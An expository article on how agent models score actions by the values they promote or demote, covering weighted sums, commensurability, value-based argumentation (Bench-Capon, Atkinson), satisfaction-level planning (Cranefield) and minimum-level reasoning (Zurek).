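# How agent models score actions for promoting or demoting values, and whether values share a common scale

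## Values, actions and norms in an agent model

In computer science, an agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Researchers who want agents to behave acceptably among people give them norms, which are rules about what an agent must, may or must not do. Many also give them values, which are standards such as privacy, equality or civility by which people judge actions and their results. A common kind of model records a number for each pair of action and value, which is positive if the action promotes (serves) the value and negative if it demotes the value (sets it back). The model then multiplies each number by the importance of the value, adds the products and picks the action with the highest total. This procedure assumes that a gain in civility and a loss of time can be added together, and philosophers disagree about whether such things can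 be.

### The agent, its world and its rules

*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) models the agent's world in a way typical of the field. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can carry it out, and postconditions, which are the facts it makes true or false. In the paper's example, a software agent plans for relief workers after an earthquake. To build a shelter, the workers need a secured and evacuated area where nobody has detected a shock. Building it takes four units of time, after which the shelter stands and the area no longer counts as evacuated. The change from the earlier state to the later one is called a transition.

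*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes norms from physical constraints because an agent can break a norm, and may face a sanction if it does. A delivery robot, for example, can drive through a red light but not through a wall. In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) write a norm as a condition together with an obligation, a permission or a prohibition of some action. "If rubbish lies in front of you, you must clean it up" is an obligation that applies only when there is rubbish in front of the agent.

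Designers can build norms into an agent so that it must comply. Shams and colleagues prefer to let the agent break a norm and incur a penalty. In their earthquake example, running a hospital is worth 25 units to the agent, and breaking the rule that water distribution must stop after a poison alarm carries a penalty of 10. If the agent could run the hospital only by breaking the water rule, it would break the rule for a net gain of 15. Shams and colleagues argue that an agent is sometimes better off violating a norm that would block an important goal. Goals and penalties share a single scale in this model, and the designer supplies the figures.

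### What agent researchers mean by a value

Norms often permit several actions. For example, a traveller may lawfully take either the train or the plane, which differ in time and money. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* proposes using norms to determine which actions are permitted and a value system to determine which are preferred. A value system is a set of values and their relative importance, expressed as either a ranking or numerical weights.

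Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *A computational framework of human values for ethical AI*, follow the social sciences in treating values as abstract human concepts that guide behaviour and whose meanings shift between contexts and over time. A program cannot check an abstract concept, so they break each value down into narrower ones until they reach a property that a program can test. In their example of a community whose members do each other favours, fairness might mean that nobody asks for more help than they have offered. Another community could break fairness down differently, so two agents that both "value fairness" might disagree about every case.

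The psychological theory of values that agent researchers cite most often is Shalom Schwartz's, published in 1992. Serramia and colleagues, relying on earlier comparisons, call it the most comprehensive model of human values. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He distinguishes ten: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for the people one knows), tradition, conformity and security. He derives them from three needs that every society must meet: individuals' biological needs, social coordination and the survival of groups. He also reports studies in more than 65 countries that support treating the ten as distinct.

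Several parts of Schwartz's theory appear almost unchanged in agent models. Values apply across situations, whereas norms usually concern particular actions. People use values as standards for judging actions, and they order values by importance. One act usually bears on several values. In Schwartz's example, going to church might, for a given person, promote tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. In his account, each value contributes to action according to how relevant it is to the act and how important it is to the person, so counting the values on each side is not enough to explain the decision. He gives no formula for combining relevance and importance.

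His questionnaire asks people to rate 56 specific values, such as social justice, as guiding principles in their lives. The answers measure how important a value is to someone, but not how far a particular act serves that value. A designer of agents who borrows the theory therefore gets a list of values and a set of priorities, but still has to find the signed numbers elsewhere.

### Rubbish in the way

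Serramia and colleagues use one example throughout their paper that illustrates most of the difficulties, and they publish a full set of scores for it. An agent hurrying to a destination finds rubbish blocking its path. It can kick the rubbish aside or carry it to a bin. Serramia and colleagues judge the two actions by civility and timeliness. Kicking the rubbish aside is quick, but it could spread the rubbish about, block somebody else's path or even hurt someone. Carrying it to a bin is civil but delays the agent.

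Both actions start from the same state, in which the agent has rubbish in front of it and has not yet reached its destination. One transition leads to a state in which the path is free and the rubbish lies to the side. The other leads to a state in which the rubbish is in the bin and the agent is running late.

Neither timeliness nor civility appears by name among Schwartz's ten values. Serramia and colleagues link timeliness to achievement, which seems a slight stretch, but they don't link civility to any of the ten. Schwartz lists politeness under conformity and protecting the environment under universalism, and keeping a street tidy could fall under either. Schwartz (2022) arranges the ten values in a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides. Achievement is opposite universalism and benevolence, while conformity is opposite self-direction and stimulation. So the hurrying agent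 faces one of the theory's standing conflicts if the designer places civility under universalism, but not if the designer places it under conformity.

A model that scores the two actions must specify which values each action affects, whether it promotes or demotes them, and by how much. These are easy to confuse because a single signed number represents all three.

An action may be relevant to some values and not others. Kicking the rubbish is relevant to civility and timeliness, but apparently not to privacy. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) leaves a transition without a label when it is relevant to none of the agent's values. A designer can easily overlook a relevant value. If a kicked bottle could hit a passer-by, for example, safety is also relevant, and a designer who omits it has in effect scored the kick at zero for safety.

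A model can record whether an action promotes or demotes a value without recording by how much. In the same work, an agent ranks safety above good conditions and good conditions above privacy, and the model labels crossing the road away from the crosswalk as demoting safety, without measuring how dangerous the crossing is. *Social Practices* (2022) doesn't use amounts either. It treats each value as an ordering of states from worse to better. An action promotes a value if every state it can lead to ranks above the present one, and demotes it if every such state ranks below. Taking children to school by bike can therefore promote a value that driving them demotes. Because the definition covers every possible outcome, kicking rubbish does not demote civility if there is some chance that the rubbish lands harmlessly in a corner and leaves the street no worse than before, even if kicking it usually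 makes a mess.

Plus and minus signs can show whether an action promotes or demotes a value, but not by how much. Kicking a paper cup and kicking a bag of broken glass both demote civility, but most people would say the second demotes it more.

### Order, amount and a common unit

Saying "by more" uses an ordinal scale, which gives only the order of things. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal. They show that Anna beat Ben and Ben beat Carla. Finishing times are cardinal because the size of the differences also has meaning. The times might show that Anna won by a second and Carla came in ten minutes later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* makes the same point with the example of someone who finds oatmeal clearly better than cereal for breakfast but can't say how much better.

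When a model adds scores across values, it matters whether those scores express more than an order. In an invented example, carrying the rubbish to the bin scores +2 on civility and −1 on timeliness, while kicking it scores −2 and +1. If both values count equally, carrying totals 1 and kicking totals −1, so the agent carries the rubbish. If kicking instead scores +5 on timeliness, it totals 3 and the agent kicks the rubbish, even though the signs are unchanged and each value still ranks the two actions in the same order. If the timeliness scores express only an order, there is no reason to prefer +1 to +5, so the sum is not a reliable basis for choosing an action.

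Two values are commensurable when their amounts can be expressed in one common unit, so that a gain in one can be set against a loss in the other. Giving each value its own cardinal scale is not enough to make them commensurable. A city could measure delay in minutes and litter in kilograms, but those scales don't determine how many minutes of delay are equivalent to a kilogram of litter.

Comparability requires only that one option be better than the other or that the two be equally good, which an agent can often determine without a common unit. For example, an agent might put civility first and consider timeliness only when two actions are equally civil. It can always decide whether to kick or carry without an exchange rate between clean streets and minutes. This possibility is easy to overlook because a common unit also produces a ranking, which can suggest that every ranking requires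 one.

Philosophers use "incommensurable" in conflicting ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers apply it to things that people can rank but cannot say by how much they differ, while others, including Joseph Raz, reserve it for things that cannot even be ranked. The current version of the entry uses it for two things when neither is better and they are not equally good. An earlier version recommended keeping the word for the lack of a cardinal scale, and called that the etymologically correct use. A sense close to this older one is more convenient for agent models, because their builders want to know whether they may add the numbers, and an agent can have a clear best action even when they may not.

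### The weighted sum

With these terms in hand, the procedure from the opening paragraph fits on one line:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{v} w_v \cdot i_v(a)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $v$ runs over the agent's values, $i_v(a)$ is the signed impact of the action on the value, and $w_v$ is the value's weight, which measures its importance. The agent takes the action with the highest score. Each part of the formula needs its own justification.

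The designer needs a reason for the choice of values, because a value missing from the sum has no effect on which action is chosen. The impacts need a reason for their size, as the invented numbers above showed, and for where zero lies. For example, the designer must decide whether walking past the rubbish is neutral or already a small failure of civility. The position of zero matters little for a single choice between actions, because raising the civility score of every action by the same amount raises all the totals equally and the same action wins. But it does change which actions count as demoting civility, so it matters to any model that treats demotion as a reason to forbid an action.

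Osman and d'Inverno let whoever builds the system represent the importance of a value as a number, a range, a probability distribution or a place in an order. The weighted sum needs numbers, which are hard to justify from a ranking alone. A ranking that puts civility above timeliness fits weights of 2 and 1 as well as weights of 10 and 1, and these can lead to different actions.

A weight also has to convert units. Suppose that carrying the rubbish adds 5 units of civility and delays the agent by 2 minutes, and that both weights are 1. The total is 5 − 2, or 3. If the designer measures the same delay in seconds, the total becomes 5 − 120, or −115. To keep the total at 3, the designer has to divide the weight of timeliness by 60, even though timeliness is as important as before. A person who rates achievement as "very important" on a questionnaire has therefore not yet supplied a weight, because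 the right weight also depends on the unit in which the model measures the impact. Putting all impacts on a scale from −1 to 1 hides this problem but does not solve it, because someone still has to decide whether the worst possible incivility and the worst possible delay are equally bad, and adjust the weights if they are not.

Finally, adding the products assumes that an action's effect on civility contributes the same amount to the total regardless of its effect on timeliness. It also assumes that a large enough gain in one value can make up for any given loss in another. That may be reasonable for a few minutes and some litter. But if the kicked rubbish could injure someone, a designer may want no saving of time to outweigh that risk, and a sum with fixed weights can guarantee this only if there is a limit to how much time the agent could save.

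## Plus and minus labels on actions, 2002 to 2008

Agent models took plus and minus signs for values from the study of argument, and partly from law. In 1993 Donald Berman and Carole Hafner, who worked on computer models of legal reasoning, noted that precedents often supply arguments for both sides of a case, and proposed that the court should then decide for the side that better serves the law's purposes. Bench-Capon generalized and formalized this idea, first in 2002 and then in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003). He also drew on the philosopher Chaim Perelman, who held that whether an argument persuades depends on its audience, and that audiences rank values differently.

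Bench-Capon opens with the example of tax policy, where some people want to raise taxes to promote equality and others want to lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides may agree that each policy would have its intended effect and that both values are good. They still disagree because they rank the values differently, so further facts would not settle the matter.

### Arguments, attacks and audiences

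Bench-Capon built on a model that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung's model contains a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which, and ignores their content. A group of arguments is defensible if no member attacks another and the group attacks every outside argument that attacks a member. The two tax arguments attack each other, because a government can't both raise and lower the same tax. Each is a defensible group on its own, so Dung's model gives no reason to choose between them.

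A value-based argumentation framework adds a set of values, a function $val$ that assigns to each argument the one value it promotes or defends, and a set of audiences. An audience is simply an ordering of the values. For an audience $a$, argument $A$ defeats argument $B$ under this condition:

$$A \text{ defeats}_a\ B \iff A \text{ attacks } B \text{ and not } val(B) >_a val(A)$$

An attack therefore fails only if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. It succeeds if both arguments promote the same value, or if the audience has no preference between their values.

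The arguments for raising and lowering taxes attack each other. For an audience that ranks equality above enterprise, only the attack on the argument for lowering taxes succeeds, so the audience accepts the argument for raising them. An audience with the opposite ranking accepts the argument for lowering taxes. Neither audience has made a logical or factual mistake. Bench-Capon treats fact as if it were a value and requires every audience to rank it first, so no audience can use its other preferences to reject the facts.

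Audiences with opposite rankings can also agree. Bench-Capon shows this with Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin in an accident and uses some that belongs to another diabetic, Carla, while she is out. Four arguments bear on the case:

- Necessity: Hal may use someone else's property to save his life. Its value is life.
- Ownership attacks Necessity, because it is wrong to infringe property rights. Its value is property.
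- Compensation attacks Ownership, because Carla's rights remain intact if Hal pays her. Its value is also property.
- Poverty attacks Compensation, because nobody should die for lack of money, so payment can't be a condition. Its value is life.

If an audience ranks life above property, Poverty defeats Compensation. Ownership is then undefeated, but its attack on Necessity fails because life ranks higher. If the audience ranks property above life, Poverty's attack fails, and Compensation defeats Ownership. Hal may take the insulin either way, although the two audiences disagree about whether he must pay. In Dung's model, where every attack succeeds, Poverty would defeat Compensation, Ownership would then defeat Necessity, and Hal would have no justification.

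Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if only some do. In the worst case, a program has to try every ordering of the values to tell which kind an argument is. Two values have 2 orderings and five have 120, but he expects most disputes to involve few values.

The framework has no minus sign yet. The complaint that Hal violates Carla's property rights appears in it as an argument that defends property.

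### From arguments to labelled transitions

The framework takes the link between an argument and its value as given. Katie Atkinson and Bench-Capon, at first with Peter McBurney, supplied that link through a template for arguments about what to do. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning* (2008) presents the template in five parts: in circumstances R, an agent should perform action A, because this leads to new circumstances S, in which goal G holds, and G promotes value V.

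A later paper, *States, goals and values*, illustrates the parts with a thirsty customer in a bar. The customer should drink a pint of lager, which will quench the thirst and so make the customer happier. The goal is to quench the thirst, which is the change the customer wants, and the value is happiness, which is the reason for wanting it. The same goal can serve different values, since a drink would promote survival for someone close to dying of thirst.

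The minus sign comes from a negative version of the template, in which an action is recommended because it avoids circumstances that would demote a value. Objections are then raised using seventeen standard questions. Several of these concern values directly, such as whether the action has a side effect that demotes the same value or another one, or whether it rules out another action that would promote a different value.

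To generate such arguments automatically, a program needs a model of the world that includes the values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon took over a transition system that Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek had designed for several agents acting at once. Besides states and the preconditions of actions, it specifies the state that results from each joint action. A joint action consists of one action by every agent, so the same act by Hal can lead to different states depending on what Carla does. Atkinson and Bench-Capon then added a set of values $V$ and a labelling function:

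$$\delta : Q \times Q \times V \rightarrow \{+, -, =\}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of states. For each transition from one state to another and each value, $\delta$ gives a plus if the transition promotes the value, a minus if it demotes the value and an equals sign if it is neutral. Models from 2019 onwards keep the pair of states but replace the three labels with numbers from −1 to 1. According to a footnote in the 2008 paper, values are descriptions such as life or liberty, and "not numeric quantities".

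The labels belong to transitions because whether an agent has gained anything depends on the state it started in. As *States, goals and values* points out, arriving in a state where one has $100 promotes wealth only if one had less before. This makes the system an early state-change formalisation. Since $\delta$ does not take the action itself as an argument, two actions that lead from the same state to the same state must get the same labels. If lying and telling the truth produced the same result, the function could not mark the lie as demoting honesty unless the designer included the fact that someone had lied in the description of the resulting state.

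The designer also has to supply the labels. *States, goals and values* calls this a weakness of the original system, because nothing in the model explains why a transition gets a plus. The paper replaces the function with explicit rules that derive a plus or minus from whether a goal holds before and after the transition. Two agents that disagree about a label can then argue about the rule behind it.

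### Hal's decision, step by step

Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe Hal and Carla each by whether they have insulin, have money and are alive. The model has two values, life and freedom, and keeps a separate copy of each for each person. A transition demotes a person's life if they die, and their freedom if they run out of money.

Suppose Hal has money but no insulin, and Carla has insulin but no money. If Hal does nothing, he dies, so the transition gets a minus for his life. If he takes Carla's insulin, the transition is neutral for every value, because at that point both people are alive and Hal still has his money. If Hal then does nothing at the next step, Carla dies, which demotes her life. If he instead pays for new insulin for her, he has no money left, which demotes his freedom.

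The paper derives thirteen arguments for its several starting states. Apart from those about who has money and about Carla buying her own replacement, which she can't afford here, four remain:

| Argument | What it recommends | Main value | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | Take the insulin, so that Hal does not die | Hal's life | Nothing |
| Leave | Do not take it, so that Carla does not die | Carla's life | Take |
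| Pay | Take it and compensate Carla, so that she lives | Carla's life | Leave |
| Keep | Take it but keep the money | Hal's freedom | Pay |

An impartial audience ranks the two lives equally and puts both above anyone's freedom. Keep attacks Pay, but the attack fails because Carla's life ranks above Hal's freedom. Pay defeats Leave because both arguments are based on Carla's life. No remaining argument defeats Take, so Hal should take the insulin and pay for it.

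A selfish Hal ranks his own life first, his own freedom second and Carla's life third. Keep now defeats Pay, so Leave survives. But Leave's attack on Take fails because Hal's life ranks above Carla's. This audience accepts taking the insulin without paying, and Carla dies. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call such a choice prudentially correct but morally impermissible.

If neither person has money, Pay is impossible. Leave then defeats Take for the impartial audience, so Hal should not take the insulin. But Hal can't know whether Carla has money, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that taking the insulin would be excusable, though not correct.

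The procedure reaches these verdicts without numbers, and anyone can trace a verdict to the ranking that produced it. But once the arguments exist, the procedure does not distinguish between promoting a value and demoting it. An argument that an act would save a person's life is as strong as an argument that it would lead to that person's death.

### How much, and how many values together

A minus can't show the size of a loss. This doesn't matter in Hal's case, where a person either has money or has none, but it does in a familiar puzzle that Atkinson and Bench-Capon work through in a later survey, *Value-based Argumentation*. A farmer must ferry a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river, one at a time, without leaving the chicken alone with either of the others. One of his values is progress. Returning to an earlier position demotes it. Rowing something back to the starting bank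 demotes it less, because the farmer may need to do this to solve the puzzle. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore treat the lesser setback as a separate value and rank it below progress.

This works well with two degrees of setback. With ten, the designer would need ten artificial values, each ranked against all the others, and would still know only the order of the setbacks, not their sizes. From 2009, other researchers instead attached numerical degrees to promotion.

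The survey's example of speed cameras shows how labels that omit the size of an effect can lead to a bad choice. A government wants to reduce road deaths. Cameras would promote life and compliance with the law but demote freedom, because they intrude on privacy. Educating motorists would also promote life but demote the budget. Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat the budget as a hard constraint and rank it first, followed by life, freedom and compliance. Assuming that cameras slow drivers down and so reduce deaths, an audience with this ranking installs cameras and rejects education. It would still reject education if the courses cost almost nothing and saved thousands of lives, because the labels would be the same.

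An audience that ranks freedom above life and leaves the rest of the order alone chooses to do nothing. Freedom defeats the argument that cameras save lives and the argument that they improve compliance separately, without the two ever being combined. Someone might reasonably think privacy matters more than either benefit alone but less than both together, and no ordering of the four values can express that view. *The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013), a survey of the field, mentions weights and "accrual" (pooling several reasons) as possible richer ways to reason about values.

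### Arguments with several values

Bench-Capon's framework gives each argument one value, but this restriction is hard to keep. In the insulin case, Atkinson and Bench-Capon credit the argument for paying Carla with promoting both her life and her freedom. Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, let an argument promote any number of values, including none. The rule for defeat then no longer works, because it compares only single values. If one argument promotes equality and its rival promotes both equality and enterprise, the rule can't determine whether the rival should win. Comparing only the highest-ranked value on each side would give an answer, but Kaci and van der Torre regard that as one of many ad hoc solutions.

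They interpret a preference between two values as a claim about two groups of arguments. "Education is preferred to enjoyment" can mean that every argument from education ranks above every argument from enjoyment, that the best of one group ranks above the best of the other, or that the worst ranks above the worst. An algorithm turns a list of such claims into a ranking of all the arguments, and the usual rule for defeat applies to that ranking. The algorithm places each argument as high as the claims allow when they compare the best arguments, and as low as they allow when they compare the worst. This choice can change the outcome, because an argument that no claim mentions gets the top rank under the first method and the bottom rank under the second.

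In their running example, someone wonders whether to watch a football final the night before an exam. One argument against watching promotes education. One argument for watching is that it would be good to discuss the match with friends the next day, which promotes enjoyment and social life. The stated preferences put education above enjoyment, social life above being alone, and health above short-term pleasure, all in the best-against-best sense. The algorithm puts the education argument in the top rank and the argument about friends in the second, so the education argument wins.

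The second value weakens the argument about friends. If that argument promoted only social life, the same algorithm would place it in the top rank, because no stated preference puts social life below anything, and it would tie with the exam argument. Because it also promotes enjoyment, which ranks below education, it drops a rank and loses. So this extension does not let several lesser values add up to outweigh a greater one.

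### Whole plans

When Hal takes the insulin, no value changes until the next transition. *States, goals and values* lists looking only one step ahead as another limitation of the original system. An agent often acts to make something possible later, and a label on the first transition gives it no reason to do so.

*A Methodology for Action-Selection using Value-Based Argumentation*, by Nawab, Bench-Capon and Dunne, compares actions in a separate final stage that doesn't use the labels. In its example, the head of a university department can afford to send two of three students to conferences. He ranks the department's esteem first, then publications, the students' experience and their happiness. Evaluating the arguments supports sending the student who has already written a paper and asking the other two to write one. Asking for a paper promotes no value by itself, so the labels don't determine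 whom to ask first. The final stage compares the actions in words, without a formula, by whether a failure would block other good actions, what opportunities they create and what risks they bring. The head of department first asks the student who has been to a conference before, because only she could go on to bring the department esteem.

In the 2022 paper *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, a robot ranks safety above staying in good condition, and good condition above privacy. The paper evaluates whole plans in a modal logic, here a logic for statements about what holds after a sequence of actions. A plan promotes a value if it reaches the goal and at least one of its steps carries a plus for that value. It demotes a value if it reaches the goal and at least one step carries a minus for that value, so a single plan can promote and demote the same value.

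A robot has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy and has three plans. Taking a short cut through a neighbour's garden demotes privacy. Taking the normal path and crossing the road away from the crosswalk promotes privacy but demotes safety. Taking the normal path, crossing safely and then stepping into water promotes privacy and safety but demotes the robot's good condition. Each promoted value (a plus) gives an argument for the plan, and each demoted value (a minus) gives an argument against it. An attack fails if the attacking argument rests on a lower-ranked value than the argument it attacks. Safety ranks highest, so nothing defeats the argument that the third plan promotes safety, and the robot chooses that plan.

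None of these plans both promotes and demotes the same value, but it is easy to construct one that does. Suppose one plan has ten steps, of which one promotes safety and nine demote it, while a rival plan promotes safety at one step and never demotes it. The nine steps that demote safety produce only one argument against the first plan. That argument and the argument for the plan both concern safety, so they defeat each other. The arguments for the two plans also defeat each other. Under the paper's more permissive standards for accepting arguments, the set of optimal plans therefore contains both plans, and under the strictest it contains neither. Counting the steps that demote safety would distinguish the two plans.

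## Degrees of promotion in the choice of plans, 2009 to 2017

Counting steps would still treat jaywalking across a quiet lane and running across a motorway as equal setbacks to safety. Plus and minus labels are also limited in an agent that serves someone for months, because a value it has long neglected may deserve more attention than one it served this morning. But the first change to the labels came from a different complaint, that people disagree about where the pluses and minuses belong.

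### Arguing about what a value means

In *Practical Reasoning Using Values*, van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues (2009) object that earlier models of argument treat it as known whether a transition promotes or demotes a value. People often dispute this because they give different meanings to the same value. The paper therefore defines a value as a preference order and adds templates for arguing about preferences. One agent can then claim that a transition promotes the value, and another can attack that claim.

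The rubbish example shows how two agents who both value civility might disagree about whether an action promotes it. The first agent ranks a street with rubbish at the side above one with rubbish blocking the path, so it judges that kicking the rubbish aside promotes civility. The second thinks a mess spread along the kerb is worse than one heap in the way, so it judges that the same kick demotes civility. They agree about what happened and how important civility is, but they can still disagree about whether blocking a path is worse than making a mess.

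Verheij (2013), in *Arguments about Values*, reaches a similar result by a different method. He uses a logic in which an argument can attack or support statements and also the links between them. An agent can therefore accept an argument but dispute that accepting it promotes the value its author claims.

An ordering of states also contains more information than a label. From the same blocked path, one action pushes the rubbish to the kerb and another kicks it into a playground. The second agent would give both actions a minus. If it also ranks rubbish in a playground below rubbish at the kerb, the ordering shows that the kick demotes civility further, but not how much further, because the scale is only ordinal.

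An ordering for civility also gives no information about timeliness. Van der Weide and colleagues use value systems to resolve conflicts between values, so they don't need to compare amounts. In a later paper, *Multi-Criteria Argument Selection In Persuasion Dialogues*, they say explicitly that their method can combine incommensurable criteria.

### Meals and satisfaction levels

*No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) does use degrees of promotion. Its model is for belief-desire-intention agents, a common design in which a program has beliefs about its surroundings, desires (goals it could pursue) and intentions (plans it has committed to). Programmers usually write the plans in advance. Each plan has a goal, a condition for using it, and a list of steps, some of which may be goals with their own plans.

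Several plans often achieve the same goal, and the programmer typically settles the choice by the order of the plans in a file or by a fixed criterion such as cost. Cranefield and colleagues think this suits an agent with one kind of task but not a companion robot for an elderly person, which makes many unrelated decisions. They give the example of someone who is trying to lose weight but eats cake on their birthday. Enjoyment can outweigh health that day, but health is still a reason to walk to the shop for the cake instead of driving.

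In Cranefield and colleagues' model, each value $v$ has a constant target $T(v)$ and a current level of satisfaction $S(v)$ on the same scale. The level falls over time if nothing promotes the value, though they leave the rate of decay open. Somebody who has gone without coffee for a long time has a low level for pleasure, which makes that value more urgent. Steps in a plan have numbers for how much they raise or lower each value's level.

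The agent chooses the plan that minimises this sum:

$$\sum_{v} sal(v,g) \times \left(\max\{T(v)-S(v),\,0\}\right)^2$$

Here $S(v)$ is the level of value $v$ after the plan, and $sal(v,g)$ is the value's salience, a given number for how much it matters to the goal $g$. For each value, the agent squares the shortfall below the target and multiplies the result by the salience. A value at or above its target contributes nothing. Squaring makes one large shortfall worse than several small ones with the same total. Cranefield and colleagues let designers replace the square with other functions.

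Their example is a robot that must serve its user a meal. It can order pizza from a multinational company (which they call "evil pizza"), fetch pizza from a local company, heat a frozen meal or make toast. The four values are the user's desire, health, wealth and sustainability. A plan's effects are the sum of the effects of its steps. Eating pizza lowers health by 5, but walking to the local company raises it by 4. The robot walks only in good weather, which has a 50% probability, so the expected effect of the local pizza on health is −3.

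Some choices also restrict later ones, since a robot that has chosen pizza can't then defrost a frozen meal. Cranefield and colleagues therefore translate the whole set of plans into constraints and use a standard solver to find the best complete course of action. The meal example has 194 variables and 370 constraints, and the solver takes about a quarter of a second.

In their main case, all four targets are 100 and all saliences are equal. The user's levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. A frozen meal changes these to 120, 60, 73 and 35. The shortfalls are 0, 40, 27 and 65, and their squares sum to 1,600 + 729 + 4,225 = 6,554. The table gives the same calculation for every meal, with saliences of 1. Its last column is for a second, invented user with levels of 20 for desire, 110 for health, 130 for wealth and 100 for sustainability.

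| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Score, first user | Score, second user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No meal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9,300 | 6,400 |
| Evil pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 | 3,625 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 | 3,600 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 | 4,900 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 | 5,625 |

Lower scores are better, so the first user should get the frozen meal. Yet Cranefield and colleagues report that their solver chose the local pizza. The formula and figures they print can't give that result with any choice of saliences, because the frozen meal leaves the user better off in health, wealth and sustainability. The pizza is better only for desire, which is already above its target and so doesn't count. Presumably the paper misprints a number or the program used a different function.

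In Cranefield and colleagues' other results, the frozen meal is best if all four values are equally pressing. Evil pizza is best if wealth matters somewhat more than the rest and sustainability doesn't matter at all, which they attribute to its lower cost. It is cheaper than the local pizza, but the frozen meal is cheaper still, so the user's desire for pizza must also play a part. If wealth overrides everything else, the robot makes toast.

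### One action with different worth

The local pizza has the same effects for both users in the table. It makes the first user's score slightly worse, from 9,300 with no meal to 9,521. For the second user, who badly wants pizza and has enough of everything else, it improves the score from 6,400 to 3,600, the best of the four meals.

The reason is easier to see with a single value. Suppose a meal raises health by 10 and the target is 100. If health starts at 50, the meal reduces the squared shortfall from 2,500 to 1,600, an improvement of 900. If health starts at 85, the improvement is only 200. If it starts at 100, the meal doesn't change the score.

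A weighted sum with a fixed impact per action can't reproduce this. If the meal has an impact of +10 on health and health has a weight of 2, the meal adds 20 to the total every time, even when the user is already perfectly healthy. Any other constant weight would also make the contribution the same in all three cases. A designer could let the impact vary with the state before the action, but the state description would then have to include the user's current level of health.

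The rule compares amounts of different values, and the exchange rate between them changes with their levels. For the first user, before the meal, one more point of sustainability would improve the score by 159, because the shortfall, which the rule squares, would drop from 80 to 79. One more point of wealth would improve it by 39. The robot would therefore give up about four points of wealth for one of sustainability, but it would give up fewer as sustainability rose and wealth fell. The saliences depend on the units, as the weights in a weighted sum do, but squaring magnifies the effect. If the designer measured wealth in units a tenth as large, its salience would have to be a hundred times smaller.

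Targets and decay suit values that resemble appetites or budgets, but they fit honesty less well. An agent whose level of honesty was well above its target could lie without penalty, because the lie would only use up some of the surplus. The designer could prevent this by setting the target too high for the agent to reach, but the agent's honesty would then always be below target.

### Minimum levels

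Tomasz Zurek's model, also from 2017, gives each value a level that the agent should reach, but treats that level as a firm minimum. *Value-Based Reasoning in Autonomous Agents* (Zurek and Mokkas, 2021) restates the model with the thirsty customer from the bar, here called John. He cares about happiness and frugality and can stay thirsty, drink one lager or drink two. Staying thirsty doesn't make him happy enough, and two lagers cost too much. He drinks one lager, which meets both minimums.

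Zurek calls such a set of minimums an abstract goal. A material goal is a particular action, performed in a particular state, that meets the minimums. The agent's owner specifies only the minimums, so the agent can find its own goals by looking for an action that satisfies them. Zurek also allows what he calls unreachable goals, in which the agent promotes one key value as far as possible while keeping the others above their minimums. If John's key value were happiness, he would choose whichever affordable option made him happiest.

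To apply these rules, the agent only has to know whether each option reaches the minimum for every value and which option ranks highest on the key value, so it needs no exchange rate between happiness and money. The minimums also rule out trade-offs that Cranefield and colleagues would permit. If the first user in the table needed a health level of at least 55, only the frozen meal would qualify, however much the user wanted pizza.

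Minimums don't settle every choice, since several options may meet them, or none may. Zurek's original model therefore also contains an order over whole sets of values, each promoted to some extent. The agent can derive part of this order. If one option promotes every value at least as much as another, and at least one value more, the agent prefers it. If each option promotes some value more than the other does, the agent needs a declared preference. For example, suppose drinking and staying thirsty are equally good for John's social relations, but drinking promotes happiness and staying thirsty promotes frugality. John prefers drinking overall if he has declared that he prefers that much happiness to that much frugality.

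The declared preference compares a particular extent of one value with a particular extent of another, without a common unit. This is an advantage in principle, because John can judge the case in front of him without deciding what happiness is worth in general. The disadvantage is the number of such judgements. Five values form 31 non-empty sets, so ten options give 310 combinations of an option and a set of values, and nearly 48,000 pairs of combinations. The agent could derive the preference for many of these pairs, but somebody would have to declare the rest.

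In *Modeling value-based reasoning for autonomous agents*, a conference paper also from 2017, Zurek and Mokkas replace the declared orders with numbers for this reason. They concede that people divide options into better and worse without attaching numbers to them, but consider numbers more natural for technical devices. Each option promotes each value to a level from 0 up to, but not including, 1. A function for each value adjusts the level for importance. The agent then combines the adjusted levels $a$ and $b$ of two values as follows:

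$$a + b - ab$$

It adds further values one at a time in the same way. In the 2021 paper's example, staying at home to work promotes productivity to degree 0.5 and saving money to 0.4, which combine to 0.7. Going to a party promotes fun to 0.6 and contact with friends to 0.4, which combine to 0.76, so the agent goes to the party.

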